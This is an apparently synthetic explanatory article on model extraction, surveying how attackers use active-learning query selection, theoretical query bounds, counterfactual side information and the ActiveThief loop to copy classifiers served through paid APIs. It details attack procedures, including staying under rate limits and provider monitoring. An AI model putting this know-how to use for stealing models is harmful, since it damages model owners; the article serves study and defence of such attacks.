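# Active learning in model extraction: choosing which queries to send to a victim model

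## What is model extraction, and why does it matter which queries are sent?

In model extraction, an attacker copies a machine-learning model that they can query but not inspect. The attacker sends inputs to the model, keeps its answers, and trains a second model on the resulting pairs. The original is called the victim model, the copy is called the substitute model, and the number of inputs for which the attacker can obtain an answer is the query budget. Active learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to train good models from few labels by choosing which items to label. It is relevant to extraction because the attacker chooses which inputs to send. If some inputs improve the substitute more than others, choosing them carefully should produce a better copy with the same budget, or an equally good copy with fewer queries.

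Most of this research concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, and most of it assumes that the victim model is offered as a commercial service. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the usual arrangement, "machine-learning-as-a-service", in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. A cloud company hosts the model, and customers query it through a programming interface (an API), typically paying per query. They can see the inputs and outputs but not the model's architecture or parameters.

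Services differ in what they return for each query. A hard label is only the victim's top class. A soft label is the full list of class probabilities, which also shows how close the runner-up was. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) list some intermediate outputs, such as the top class with its score or the scores of the few likeliest classes, and expect attacks to improve with each increase in access. In *ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) sent 10,000 queries to a victim that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Their substitute model agreed with the victim on 64.20% of test images when trained on hard labels and on 77.29% when trained on soft labels.

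*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the attack in its present form and gave three reasons an attacker may want a copy of a model: to stop paying for queries, to learn something about the private training data, and to find inputs that evade a spam or fraud filter. Jagielski and colleagues sort such motives into theft and reconnaissance, which require different things from the copy.

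### Accuracy, agreement and functional equivalence

A thief wants a substitute that does the job well. The measure for that is accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the substitute gives the true class. Someone preparing a further attack on the victim wants a substitute that behaves as the victim does, errors included. The measure for that is agreement, which many papers call fidelity. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, write it for a victim $f$, a substitute $\tilde f$ and a set $D$ of test inputs as

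$$\text{Agreement}(f,\tilde f, D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x)=\tilde f(x)\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the two models name the same class and 0 otherwise. The true class appears nowhere in the formula.

If the victim classifies eight of ten test pictures correctly, a substitute that repeats all ten of its answers has 100% agreement and 80% accuracy. A substitute that classifies every picture correctly has 100% accuracy but only 80% agreement. A third substitute could also get eight right but make its two errors on pictures the victim classified correctly. It would then have the same accuracy as the victim but agree with it on only six pictures.

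If the victim has accuracy $a$ and the substitute accuracy $b$, their agreement lies between $a+b-1$ and $1-|a-b|$. The lower bound holds because the models agree whenever both are right. Two accurate models of an easy task therefore agree on most inputs even if neither is a copy of the other, so high agreement on handwritten digits, for example, is weaker evidence of successful copying than the same agreement on a hard task.

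Agreement and accuracy can also diverge on commercial services. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted substitutes from several companies' APIs for recognising emotions in faces. Among the face datasets they used to attack Amazon's service, the one that gave the highest agreement also gave the lowest accuracy.

Functional equivalence is a stricter goal, requiring $\tilde f(x)=f(x)$ for every possible input, including inputs that nobody would ever send. The parameters can still differ, since different parameters can compute the same function. In a common kind of network, for instance, one can double the weights going into a neuron and halve those coming out without changing any answer. Even so, Jagielski and colleagues prove that functional equivalence can require an infeasible number of queries. They construct two-layer networks of width $3k$ that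 take on the order of $p^k$ queries to extract, where $p$ is the number of values an input feature can take (256 for an ordinary pixel). Such a network can give a non-zero output on only a fraction $p^{-k}$ of the input space, and in the worst case the attacker has to search the whole space to find it.

An attacker who trains on the victim's answers, then, can realistically aim for high agreement only on a particular kind of input, and even that seems to have a ceiling. Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's own training set and repeatedly trained copies of a clothing-image classifier, varying only the random elements of training. Agreement reached only about 93.4% on test images, for models with around 90% accuracy, and about 60% on uniformly random inputs. An agreement figure therefore means little unless we know which inputs are in $D$. In both of their papers, Pal and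 colleagues use held-out test data from the victim's task for $D$, which the attacker never sees during extraction.

### Why labels are scarce

Price is the most obvious limit on queries, but alone it is often a weak one. Tramèr and colleagues reported that in 2016 Amazon charged \$0.0001 per prediction and Google let model owners set a price of at least \$0.50 per thousand. At Amazon's rate, 30,000 queries would have cost \$3. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) put the cost of a reasonable copy of an image-analysis API at about \$30. Price matters more when copying a model takes so many queries that paying for normal use of the original would be cheaper. Tramèr and colleagues said this might apply to their own attacks on neural networks, which used more than 100,000 queries per model.

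Rate limits can restrict an attacker more than price does. Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018), in *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, used a text-analysis service that allowed 1,000 free calls a day, so their 10,000 labels represent at least ten days of calls. They add that a provider may block a user who calls too often. With such monitoring, every query carries a small risk of discovery, regardless of its price. Pal and colleagues, in their 2019 paper, represent all these constraints as a fixed budget, with each query using part of it. This is convenient, but it treats all queries as equally conspicuous, while a provider who looks at what customers send may find some queries more suspicious than others.

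### How extraction differs from distillation

The training step is also used in ordinary engineering. In knowledge distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", often because the student is smaller and cheaper to run. Liang and colleagues build their basic attack directly on this technique, training the substitute to minimise the difference between its class probabilities and the victim's.

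Model extraction differs from distillation in the position of the person doing the training. Orekondy and colleagues treat distillation as the special case of their problem in which the trainer knows the task and the data and can see inside the teacher. This trainer usually owns the teacher, or has its owner's consent, and can run the entire training set through it at little cost, so they rarely need to choose which items to label. An extraction attacker has neither the training data nor free access to the victim's answers, so they must choose inputs before any training.

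### Active learning and its three settings

In active learning, a learner sends an input to an "oracle", a source of correct labels, receives its label, and uses what it has learned so far to choose the next input. Traditionally the oracle is a human annotator, and the expense is the annotator's time. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that an extraction attack can fairly be described as active learning with the victim model as the oracle.

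Replacing the human annotator with a victim model changes two things. The victim will usually return a class even for an input that a person could not make sense of. And if the attacker wants the substitute to agree with the victim, the victim's label cannot be wrong, because the substitute should learn the victim's mistakes too.

Researchers divide active learning into three settings by where the inputs come from. In the stream setting, inputs arrive one at a time, like sensor readings, and the learner must query each one or discard it permanently. In the pool setting, the learner has a fixed collection of unlabelled inputs and can compare them all before choosing which to query. In query synthesis, the learner generates its own inputs, which need not follow any natural data distribution.

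Chandrasekaran and colleagues regard query synthesis as the proper model of extraction. Their attacker knows nothing about the victim's data and can send any input, and they show formally that a learner in this setting is already an extraction attack. The argument is persuasive for simple models. For neural networks that read images or text, most attackers in the literature instead draw queries from a pool of existing inputs, largely for practical reasons. Nearly all possible images look like static, from which a network learns very little about photographs. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried querying with Gaussian noise and found that their substitute models failed to learn. Later attackers trained generative models to produce more useful inputs, but according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional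 Neural Networks* (2023), those attacks need millions of queries, while attacks with public images need thousands. Liang and colleagues add that commercial services tend to reject noise images.

Unlabelled photographs and text, on the other hand, cost almost nothing. The attacker can store a hundred thousand of them and score every one with the current substitute without querying the victim. This also makes the stream setting unnecessary for most purposes, since its defining restriction is that the learner cannot go back to an item, and an attacker who has stored the items can.

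### What the pool contains

Intuitively, the best pool is in-distribution data, meaning inputs that resemble the victim's training data. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, notes that attackers typically have little or no access to the training data itself. But Jagielski and colleagues argue that a thief plausibly has similar data, since they presumably have inputs of their own to classify.

The alternative is unrelated public data of the same medium, such as general photographs for an image classifier or encyclopedia articles for a classifier of film reviews. In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) made copies that reached at least 93.7% of the original models' performance with images from outside the victim's domain, and at least 98.6% once they added images from inside it. The third kind of pool is random noise, which takes no effort to collect but is close to useless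 in most cases, as the figures from *ACTIVETHIEF* show. Pal and colleagues queried each victim with a whole public pool (about 120,000 images from the ImageNet collection or 89,000 pieces of Wikipedia text) and, separately, with 100,000 noise samples.

| Victim's task | Agreement, public pool | Agreement, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.54% | 20.56% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 84.99% | 10.62% |
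| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 93.68% | 45.53% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 86.21% | 75.79% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 86.38% | 53.23% |
| News topics (AG News) | 90.07% | 35.50% |

With ten classes, 10.62% is about what random guessing would achieve. Pal and colleagues explain that the victim rarely assigns some classes to noise, so the substitute gets too few examples of those classes to learn them. Photographs produce a wider range of predictions, even when the victim was trained only on digits.

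Public data had a 3.4-fold advantage over noise on average, but the advantage varied by dataset, and noise did rather well on MR. ImageNet is also only partly unrelated to CIFAR-10, since it includes many animals and vehicles, which are what CIFAR-10 consists of. The digit result is clearer evidence that unrelated data can work, though digits are also the easiest of the image tasks.

### From 2016 to 2020

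Attackers have chosen queries where the substitute model is uncertain since the first modern extraction attacks. Tramèr and colleagues did not need to choose queries this way when a service returned confidence values. A logistic regression model, which computes a weighted sum of its $d$ input features, has $d+1$ unknown parameters, so the confidence values from $d+1$ random queries give enough equations to solve for them.

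Adaptive retraining is an attack on services that return only hard labels. The attacker divides the query budget into rounds, sends random inputs in the first, and trains a substitute model on the victim's answers. In each later round, the attacker picks new inputs near the substitute's decision boundary, where its prediction switches from one class to another, then queries the victim and retrains the substitute. Against linear two-class models, the method needed 827 queries on average to match the victim on over 99% of tested inputs. An older attack by Lowd and Meek, designed for such models, needed about 2,050. Against neural networks, adaptive retraining was little better than uniformly random queries. Both results come from the paper that proposed adaptive retraining, and much of the later literature is in effect a dispute over which result is typical.

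Papernot and colleagues took a different approach that year. They wanted adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the victim misclassifies them, so the substitute needed to match the victim's decision boundaries more than its accuracy. They started from a small seed set and, in each round, added a copy of every input shifted slightly in a direction to which the substitute's output was sensitive. This doubled the set each round, so 100 digits drawn by hand on a trackpad became 6,400 inputs after six rounds. That substitute reached an accuracy of 67.00%, and one grown from 150 real test images reached 81.20%. Both scores are poor for digit recognition, but the victim, which the researchers had trained through a commercial API, misclassified up to 84.24% of the adversarial examples built on the better substitute.

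Attacks that select queries from collected data appeared in 2018. Shi and colleagues gathered tweets, trained an initial substitute on 100 labelled ones, and then queried only tweets whose score fell near the substitute's threshold between "subjective" and "objective". They judged tweets one by one, so the method resembles the stream setting more closely. With 1,107 training examples, their substitute disagreed with the service on about 19% of test texts, compared with about 31% when tweets were chosen at random. The test set had only 100 texts, so the difference is about a dozen texts. The random baseline also did no better with 1,107 examples than with 324, even though a larger network trained on 5,000 labels reduced disagreement to about 13%, which suggests that the baseline was weak.

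*Copycat CNN*, from the same year, showed that unrelated images could be used to extract a model, but it did not set a query budget or choose among the images. Orekondy and colleagues set a budget and selected their queries. They described their attack as a special case of pool-based active learning in which the attacker assembles the pool without knowing the victim's data, and they used reinforcement learning to train a selection procedure that saved queries in some settings. Pal and colleagues then applied established selection rules from the active-learning literature to large public pools, first in 2019 and then in *ACTIVETHIEF*, where the attacker queries in rounds and retrains after each. Using 10 to 30% of the pool, they reported 61.52% to 98.18% agreement with the victim, depending on the task and budget.

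Jagielski and colleagues tried to reduce the number of queries with semi-supervised learning, which also trains on unlabelled examples, and suggested that it could be combined with active learning. The basic setup has hardly changed since. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still treats as standard an attacker who queries the victim on an auxiliary dataset and trains on the returned probabilities.

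## How many queries can selection save in theory?

Learning theorists judge a method by how many labels it needs to bring its error below a chosen level $\varepsilon$. With random sampling, that number usually grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, so halving the error doubles the number of labels needed. For some simple kinds of model, choosing the queries slows the growth to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each halving of the error adds only a fixed number of queries.

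### A threshold on a line

The standard example is a victim model that takes one number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it. Suppose the attacker wants to locate the threshold to within 0.01. A binary search starts by querying 0.5. If the answer is "yes", the threshold lies in the lower half, so the next query is 0.25. Each answer halves the interval that can contain the threshold, so after seven queries its length is $1/2^7$, or about 0.008.

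Random queries locate the threshold only to within the gap between the highest query answered "no" and the lowest answered "yes". After $n$ queries this gap is about $2/(n+1)$ on average, so narrowing it to 0.01 takes about 200 queries. Narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 random queries but only ten with binary search. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) both use this example to contrast query counts of order $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

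Most of the saving comes from using earlier answers to choose later queries. Sending 99 evenly spaced queries, all fixed in advance, would also narrow the interval to 0.01, so good spacing alone only halves the number of queries that random sampling needs. But the attacker can send queries in batches instead of waiting for each answer. Nine evenly spaced queries narrow the interval to 0.1, and nine more inside it narrow it to 0.01, for a total of 18 queries in two rounds.

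*Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (Black, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this trade-off for victims whose classes are boxes, where each class occupies one range of values on every feature. With $k$ boxes, $d$ features and a pool of $n$ points, a learner needs on the order of $kd\log(n/kd)$ queries to determine every label in the pool, and about $\log_2(n/kd)$ rounds are enough. If several points have the same label, every pool point inside the smallest box around them must have it too, so the learner skips those points and queries a random one from the rest. In the worst case, no other way of choosing queries reduces the number needed by more than a constant factor.

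### Halfspaces

A halfspace is the many-feature version of the threshold. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the input's $d$ features and labels the input by the sum's sign, so the decision boundary is flat (a line for two features, a plane for three). A logistic regression model that returns only hard labels is a halfspace.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues set out the known bounds for this class. Passive learning, in which the labelled examples are random, needs on the order of

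$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

labels. Active learning can reduce this to the order of

$$d\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

The ratio between the two is $1/\varepsilon$, so at an error of 1%, the active learner would need about a hundredth of the labels, up to constants and smaller factors that the bounds leave out.

The passive bound holds for any distribution of inputs. The active bound requires the boundary to pass through the origin and the inputs to follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian or another log-concave one (roughly, a density with a single peak that falls off at least exponentially). Both bounds assume that some halfspace reproduces all of the victim's answers.

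Under those conditions there is little room for improvement. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) notes that describing a halfspace to accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. A hard label from a two-class victim carries at most one bit, so extraction needs at least about that many queries.

### Why a query-synthesis learner is already an attack

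To apply these results about learners to attackers, Chandrasekaran and colleagues define extraction as an experiment. A server holds a victim model $f^*$ from a class $\mathcal F$ that the attacker knows, such as all halfspaces over $d$ features. The attacker sends up to $q$ inputs, receives $f^*(x)$ for each, and outputs a substitute $\hat f$. The attempt succeeds if $\mathrm{Err}(\hat f)\le\varepsilon$, for an error measure fixed beforehand. An attack that succeeds with probability at least $\gamma$ against every model in the class is an $\varepsilon$-extraction attack of complexity $q$ and confidence $\gamma$.

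Any query-synthesis learner that reaches error $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ after $q$ queries can be used as an $\varepsilon$-extraction attack of complexity $q$ and confidence $1-\delta$. The attacker runs the learner and forwards its queries to the server. The learner generates its own inputs, so the attacker doesn't need samples of the victim's data. The server returns the same answers as the learner's oracle would, so the learner's guarantee also holds for the attack.

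An attacker can also run a pool-based learner, but its guarantee covers only inputs distributed like the pool. If the pool is made up of photographs unrelated to the victim's task, the theorem does not guarantee that the extracted model will agree with the victim on inputs from that task.

To use such a learner, the attacker also has to know what kind of model the victim is, and the learner's error measure may not be the one the attacker cares about. For halfspaces, Chandrasekaran and colleagues use geometric error, the distance $\lVert w-w^*\rVert_2$ between the two models' weight vectors after both are scaled to length one. They acknowledge that this often has no direct correlation with error on real inputs. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a geometric error of $10^{-4}$ means the models disagree on about three inputs in 100,000. If many real inputs lie close to the boundary,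 disagreement could be much more common.

### Experiments on simple models

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the idea on linear classifiers they had trained on standard datasets. Their algorithm tracks the halfspaces still consistent with the victim's answers and synthesises each query to shrink that set quickly. For the largest victim, a handwritten-digit classifier with 64 features, about 900 hard labels brought the geometric error to $10^{-4}$ or less. An attacker given confidence values could solve for the weights with about 65 queries, so withholding those values made the attack roughly 14 times more expensive, but it still cost only \$0.09 at Amazon's rate.

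On a breast cancer dataset, the older attack by Lowd and Meek used more than 900 queries and ended with a geometric error of 0.162, whereas the newer algorithm got below $10^{-4}$ with 400. The older attack also needs more queries when one of the victim's weights is very small.

For curved boundaries, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used kernel support vector machines, which classify an input by its weighted similarity to stored training examples. Adaptive retraining finds boundary points by line search, and each step of the search can require a query to the victim. Their variant generates random points, scores them all with the substitute, and queries the victim only on the point nearest the substitute's boundary before retraining.

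| Dataset | Adaptive retraining: queries | Accuracy | Variant: queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult (income) | 10,901 | 96.98% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

The variant reportedly needed 5 to 224 times fewer queries than adaptive retraining. This probably overstates the improvement, because on three of the four datasets the variant's substitute was about 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate, and adaptive retraining might also have reached those lower accuracies with fewer queries. The Adult result doesn't have this problem, but it took only 48 queries, so the victim's boundary there was presumably easy to learn. The comparison also has no random-sampling baseline, so it shows that one way of selecting queries beats another, but not how much selection itself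 contributes.

### What side information is worth

A decision tree tests individual features one after another until it reaches a leaf, which determines the class. Tramèr and colleagues had extracted trees with path-finding, an attack that requires the service to return an identifier for the leaf as well as the class. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried to extract trees without the identifier. Their learner goes through random inputs one at a time and is most likely to query an input when two trees fit the earlier labels almost equally well but assign that input different classes.

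| Dataset | Victim's accuracy | Path-finding: queries | Label-only learner: queries | Its substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 81.2% | 18,323 | 244,188 | 80.2% |
| Steak survey | 52.1% | 5,205 | 1,334 | 73.1% |
| Iris | 86.8% | 246 | 361 | 89.4% |
| GSS happiness survey | 79% | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.3% |

On two datasets the label-only learner needed about 13 times as many queries as path-finding. It needed fewer only on the steak survey, where it copied the victim poorly. The copy's accuracy there differs from the victim's by 21 percentage points, so the two models can agree on at most 79% of the test inputs.

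Black and colleagues' results help explain why leaf identifiers are so valuable. If every leaf has its own label, a learner can determine a tree with a fixed number of leaves over a pool of $n$ points with on the order of $d+\log n$ queries. If the leaves share just two labels, some trees require a number of queries proportional to $n$, so selection saves at most a constant factor. Leaf identifiers in effect turn the second problem into the first. Tramèr and colleagues make a similar comparison for trees with yes/no features: path-finding takes on the order of $md$ queries for $m$ leaves, while the earlier label-only algorithm they cite has complexity polynomial in $d$ and $2^{\delta}$ for a tree of depth $\delta$.

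Some services deliberately disclose side information to explain their decisions. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that would have received a different answer, such as the income at which a bank would have approved a loan. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that a single counterfactual can reveal a halfspace exactly if the service measures nearness by Euclidean distance. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the change in the input gives the direction of the weights, and the counterfactual gives the boundary's position. If the input is $(1,1)$ and the counterfactual is $(3,2)$, the change is $(2,1)$ and the boundary is the line $2x_1+x_2=8$.

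Counterfactuals reveal less under other measures of distance. If the service measures distance by adding up the changes to individual features, the nearest counterfactual typically changes only the most influential feature, and the bound rises to $d+1$ counterfactuals. Robust counterfactuals, which lie slightly beyond the boundary so that small deviations do not undo them, double the number of queries because the attacker also needs an ordinary label for each. Even then, a model with 64 features would take at most 130 queries, compared with about 900 in the hard-label experiment. These bounds assume exact counterfactuals and features that can take any real value, so they do not apply to many loan applications.

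Otto and colleagues also consider an attacker who already has some answers and cannot freely design new queries. They show that linear programming can determine whether those answers imply the label of another input. The attacker could use this test to avoid paying for labels they can deduce.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives an attack on decision trees that starts with the whole input space as one box. The attacker queries the centre and requests a counterfactual, the nearest point in the box with a different class. That point shows where the tree splits a feature, so the attacker divides the box there and repeats this on each part. A box with no counterfactual contains only one class and needs no further queries.

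They assess the attack by competitive analysis, a technique for algorithms that must act before they have all the relevant information. An attack is $c$-competitive if it never needs more than $c$ times the queries that an omniscient attacker would need for an exact extraction. For a tree with $n$ split levels over $m$ features, their attack has a ratio of at most

$$\frac{2\left(1+\frac{n}{m}\right)^m-1}{2n+1}.$$

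For ten splits, the ratio is about 3.4 with two features and about 97 with ten features. No method that repeatedly divides the space in this way can guarantee a better ratio.

Typical trees seem to be easier than this worst case. In experiments by Khouna and colleagues, the attack recovered trees exactly with orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. However, the two attacks use different side information, so the result reflects the value of counterfactuals as much as the algorithm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) discusses the wider problem that explanations that make a model more accountable can also expose it.

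### Targets on which selection saves little

Binary search works on a threshold because each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose instead that the victim answers "yes" only inside an interval of length 0.01. Nearly every query returns "no", which rules out very little, so the attacker may need about 100 queries just to find the interval. Wang and Dughmi show that learning intervals takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries in the worst case, whether the learner picks them from a pool or synthesises them. The same difficulty makes it infeasible to extract the two-layer networks that Jagielski and colleagues constructed.

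Even halfspaces can be this hard if the learner is restricted to a pool. If all the pool's points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. A learner that has received "no" for every point but one therefore still cannot deduce the last answer, so it may have to query the entire pool. A learner that can synthesise inputs can also query points off the circle, and Wang and Dughmi prove that this restores the $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rate for two features.

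Hanneke and Yang turn this idea into a general criterion in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014). The star number of a class is the size of the largest set of points where, starting from some model in the class, switching to another model in the class can change any one point's label and leave the rest unchanged. It is two for thresholds, because only the nearest point on either side can change label alone. It is infinite for the points on the circle. When there is no noise, a finite star number guarantees that pool-based learning can achieve the logarithmic rate, while an infinite one means that it needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries in the worst case.

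The circle is artificial, but Diakonikolas and colleagues find a similar problem with Gaussian data when the boundary does not pass through the origin. If the smaller class contains a fraction $p$ of inputs, the learner needs about $1/p$ labels to find its first example of that class. In high dimensions, that example hardly helps it find the next, because random points are almost perpendicular to one another. The learner has to find roughly $d$ examples before their average points in a useful direction. With a pool of $m$ points, an accurate copy therefore takes on the order of $d/(p\log m)$ labels, up to smaller factors, and the pool would have to be exponentially large in $d$ for active learning to help substantially.

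Synthesising queries reduces the number needed to about $1/p$, plus a term that grows with $d$ and only slowly with $1/\varepsilon$. If the learner starts with a few examples of the rare class, the $1/p$ term disappears. For someone copying a fraud filter that flags one transaction in a thousand, a few known frauds might therefore save more queries than a better selection rule.

Even so, Hanneke (2012), in *Activized Learning*, proved that without noise, any passive algorithm for a broad family of classes can be converted into an active one that needs fewer labels for every nontrivial target as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. The interval example shows how this fits with the worst-case results. Once the attacker has found the interval, two binary searches locate its ends, and the number of queries needed to find it does not grow as the attacker demands more precision. But an attacker with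 a small query budget may run out of queries before finding the interval.

### When no substitute matches the victim

So far, some model in the attacker's class could reproduce every answer. This fails if the attacker trains a halfspace to copy a decision tree, for instance, or if the provider randomises answers as a defence. Let $\nu$ be the error that remains with the best model in the class, and suppose the attacker wants to come within $\varepsilon$ of it. Leaving out smaller terms, Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the costs as

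$$\text{passive: } d\,\frac{\nu+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{active: } \theta d\,\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For halfspaces through the origin, it equals the number of features. No active algorithm can improve on $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries in the worst case, so the number of queries no longer grows logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$, and halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it.

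The factor $\theta$ is the disagreement coefficient. Models that each differ from the best one on at most a fraction $r$ of inputs may differ from it on different inputs, so together they may cover a region much larger than $r$. $\theta$ is roughly the largest ratio of that region's size to $r$. For thresholds it is 2, because near-best thresholds differ from the best one only on inputs immediately to its left or right. When $\theta$ is large, good candidates disagree almost everywhere, so the learner cannot use their disagreement to choose which inputs to query.

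For $\nu=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, passive learning needs about $1{,}100\,d$ queries and active learning about $100\,\theta d$. Active learning can therefore reduce the number of queries by a factor of up to 11, but if $\theta$ is 11 or more, the bound implies no saving.

*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed $\theta$ from the leading term. For the best active algorithm, that term is now always smaller than the number of queries passive learning needs, by a factor proportional to $\nu$. An attacker whose model class fits the victim to within 10% can thus hope for roughly a tenfold saving on the leading term, however small $\varepsilon$ becomes. The remaining terms may still matter when the attacker can send few queries.

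Finding the best queries is also computationally hard. Price and Zhou describe an algorithm in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) that comes within a factor of order $\log|H|$ of the fewest possible queries, for any finite class of $|H|$ two-class models and any input distribution. They prove that improving on this factor in general is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it.

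Neural networks fall outside most of this theory. The algorithms above typically work by ruling out candidate models, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider it very complicated to analyse how one answer changes the set of networks that remain possible. *Active Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhu, 2022) gave the first near-optimal guarantees for deep active learning. One guarantee requires low noise and still includes the disagreement coefficient. The other needs a number of labels polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and has no noise condition, but the classifier may decline to answer on some inputs. Both assume the target function is smooth to some degree, and it is unclear whether a commercial image classifier queried with public photographs would satisfy their assumptions. Attackers can still query such a model where their substitute is least certain, as binary search does, but they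 have no comparable guarantee that this will save labels.

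## How does the attack choose its next queries?

ActiveThief (Pal et al., 2020) uses the current substitute model to choose each batch of queries from a pool of public images or text. Several later attacks keep this loop but change the rule for picking queries. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and found that active learning was the most common way of reducing the number of queries, although only eight papers used it.

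### The ActiveThief loop

1. The attacker draws a random set of items, called the seed, from the pool.
2. They send these items to the victim and keep its answers as labels.
3. They train the substitute on all the items labelled so far.
4. They run the substitute on every pool item that has no label yet, which gives a list of class probabilities for each one.
5. They apply a selection rule to these lists to choose the next batch, then return to step 2.

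After a fixed number of rounds, the attacker trains the substitute one last time and keeps the result.

Pal and colleagues also spend a fifth of the budget on validation. The attacker has the victim label some random items, checks the substitute against them during training, and keeps the version that does best. For a total budget $B$, a validation share $\eta$, a seed of $k_0$ items and $N$ rounds, the batch size is

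$$k=\frac{(1-\eta)B-k_0}{N}.$$

In the experiments, the seed was a tenth of the budget. A budget of 10,000 queries over ten rounds is split into 2,000 for validation, 1,000 for the seed and 700 for each batch. The selection rule therefore determines only 7,000 of the queries, and the other 3,000 are random.

Only the second of the five steps queries the victim. In this example, with 100,000 images in the pool, the substitute makes about 960,000 predictions over the ten rounds, while the attacker sends the victim 10,000 queries. The substitute also provides full class probabilities, so an attacker can use probability-based selection rules even when the service returns only hard labels.

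### Whose uncertainty the score measures

The scores measure the substitute's uncertainty, not the victim's. When the substitute gives two classes 50% each, the victim may still be 99% sure of its answer. A weakness of these rules is that if the substitute is confident about an item but disagrees with the victim, the item gets a low priority and the mistake may remain when the attack ends. For example, suppose the victim recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign but assigned none of the seed images to one of them. The substitute has learned to give that class almost no probability, and it may confidently assign those signs to other classes.

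An attacker can't choose queries by the victim's own uncertainty, because even a service that returns probabilities returns them only after the query is sent. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who wants to avoid queries that reveal a lot about the victim, because the provider requires more computation from the user for those. In one of the attacks tested, the attacker estimated the victim's uncertainty from the substitute's and queried the items with the lowest values. On in-distribution data, the victim was less uncertain about these items than about random ones, so the substitute's uncertainty is at least a rough guide to the victim's. However, most of the resulting copies were less accurate.

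### Entropy, least confidence and margin

Let $p_j(x)$ be the probability that the substitute gives to class $j$ for item $x$, and let $p_{(1)}(x)$ and $p_{(2)}(x)$ be its highest and second-highest probabilities. Entropy, the uncertainty score in ActiveThief, uses the whole list:

$$H(x)=-\sum_j p_j(x)\log p_j(x).$$

The entropy of an item's predicted class probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. The attacker queries the $k$ items with the highest entropy.

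Least confidence uses only the top probability, and the attacker queries the items with the highest values of

$$LC(x)=1-p_{(1)}(x).$$

In *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, Ducoffe and Precioso (2018) describe uncertainty sampling as querying the items with the least confident predictions, but they use entropy in their experiments.

Margin, which Dziedzic and colleagues call the gap, compares the two likeliest classes:

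$$M(x)=p_{(1)}(x)-p_{(2)}(x).$$

Here the attacker queries the items with the lowest values, since a small margin means that the top two classes are nearly tied.

The three scores can rank the same items differently. Suppose the pool has four items left and the victim has three classes (the entropies use natural logarithms):

| Item | Substitute's probabilities | Entropy | Least confidence | Margin |
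|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.089 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.742 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.819 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.232 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

Entropy gives the order A, C, B, D. Least confidence gives A, B, C, D, and margin gives B, A, C, D. An attacker with one query left would send A under entropy or least confidence and B under margin. With two queries left, they would send A and C under entropy, but A and B under the other two rules.

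The measures disagree mostly about B. The substitute gives B's third class almost no probability and splits the rest almost evenly between the other two, so the margin is tiny. The near-zero third class also lowers B's entropy enough to rank it behind C, even though one class is clearly the most likely for C. Least confidence uses only the top class's probability, so it ranks A first, at 0.40, and B second, at 0.50.

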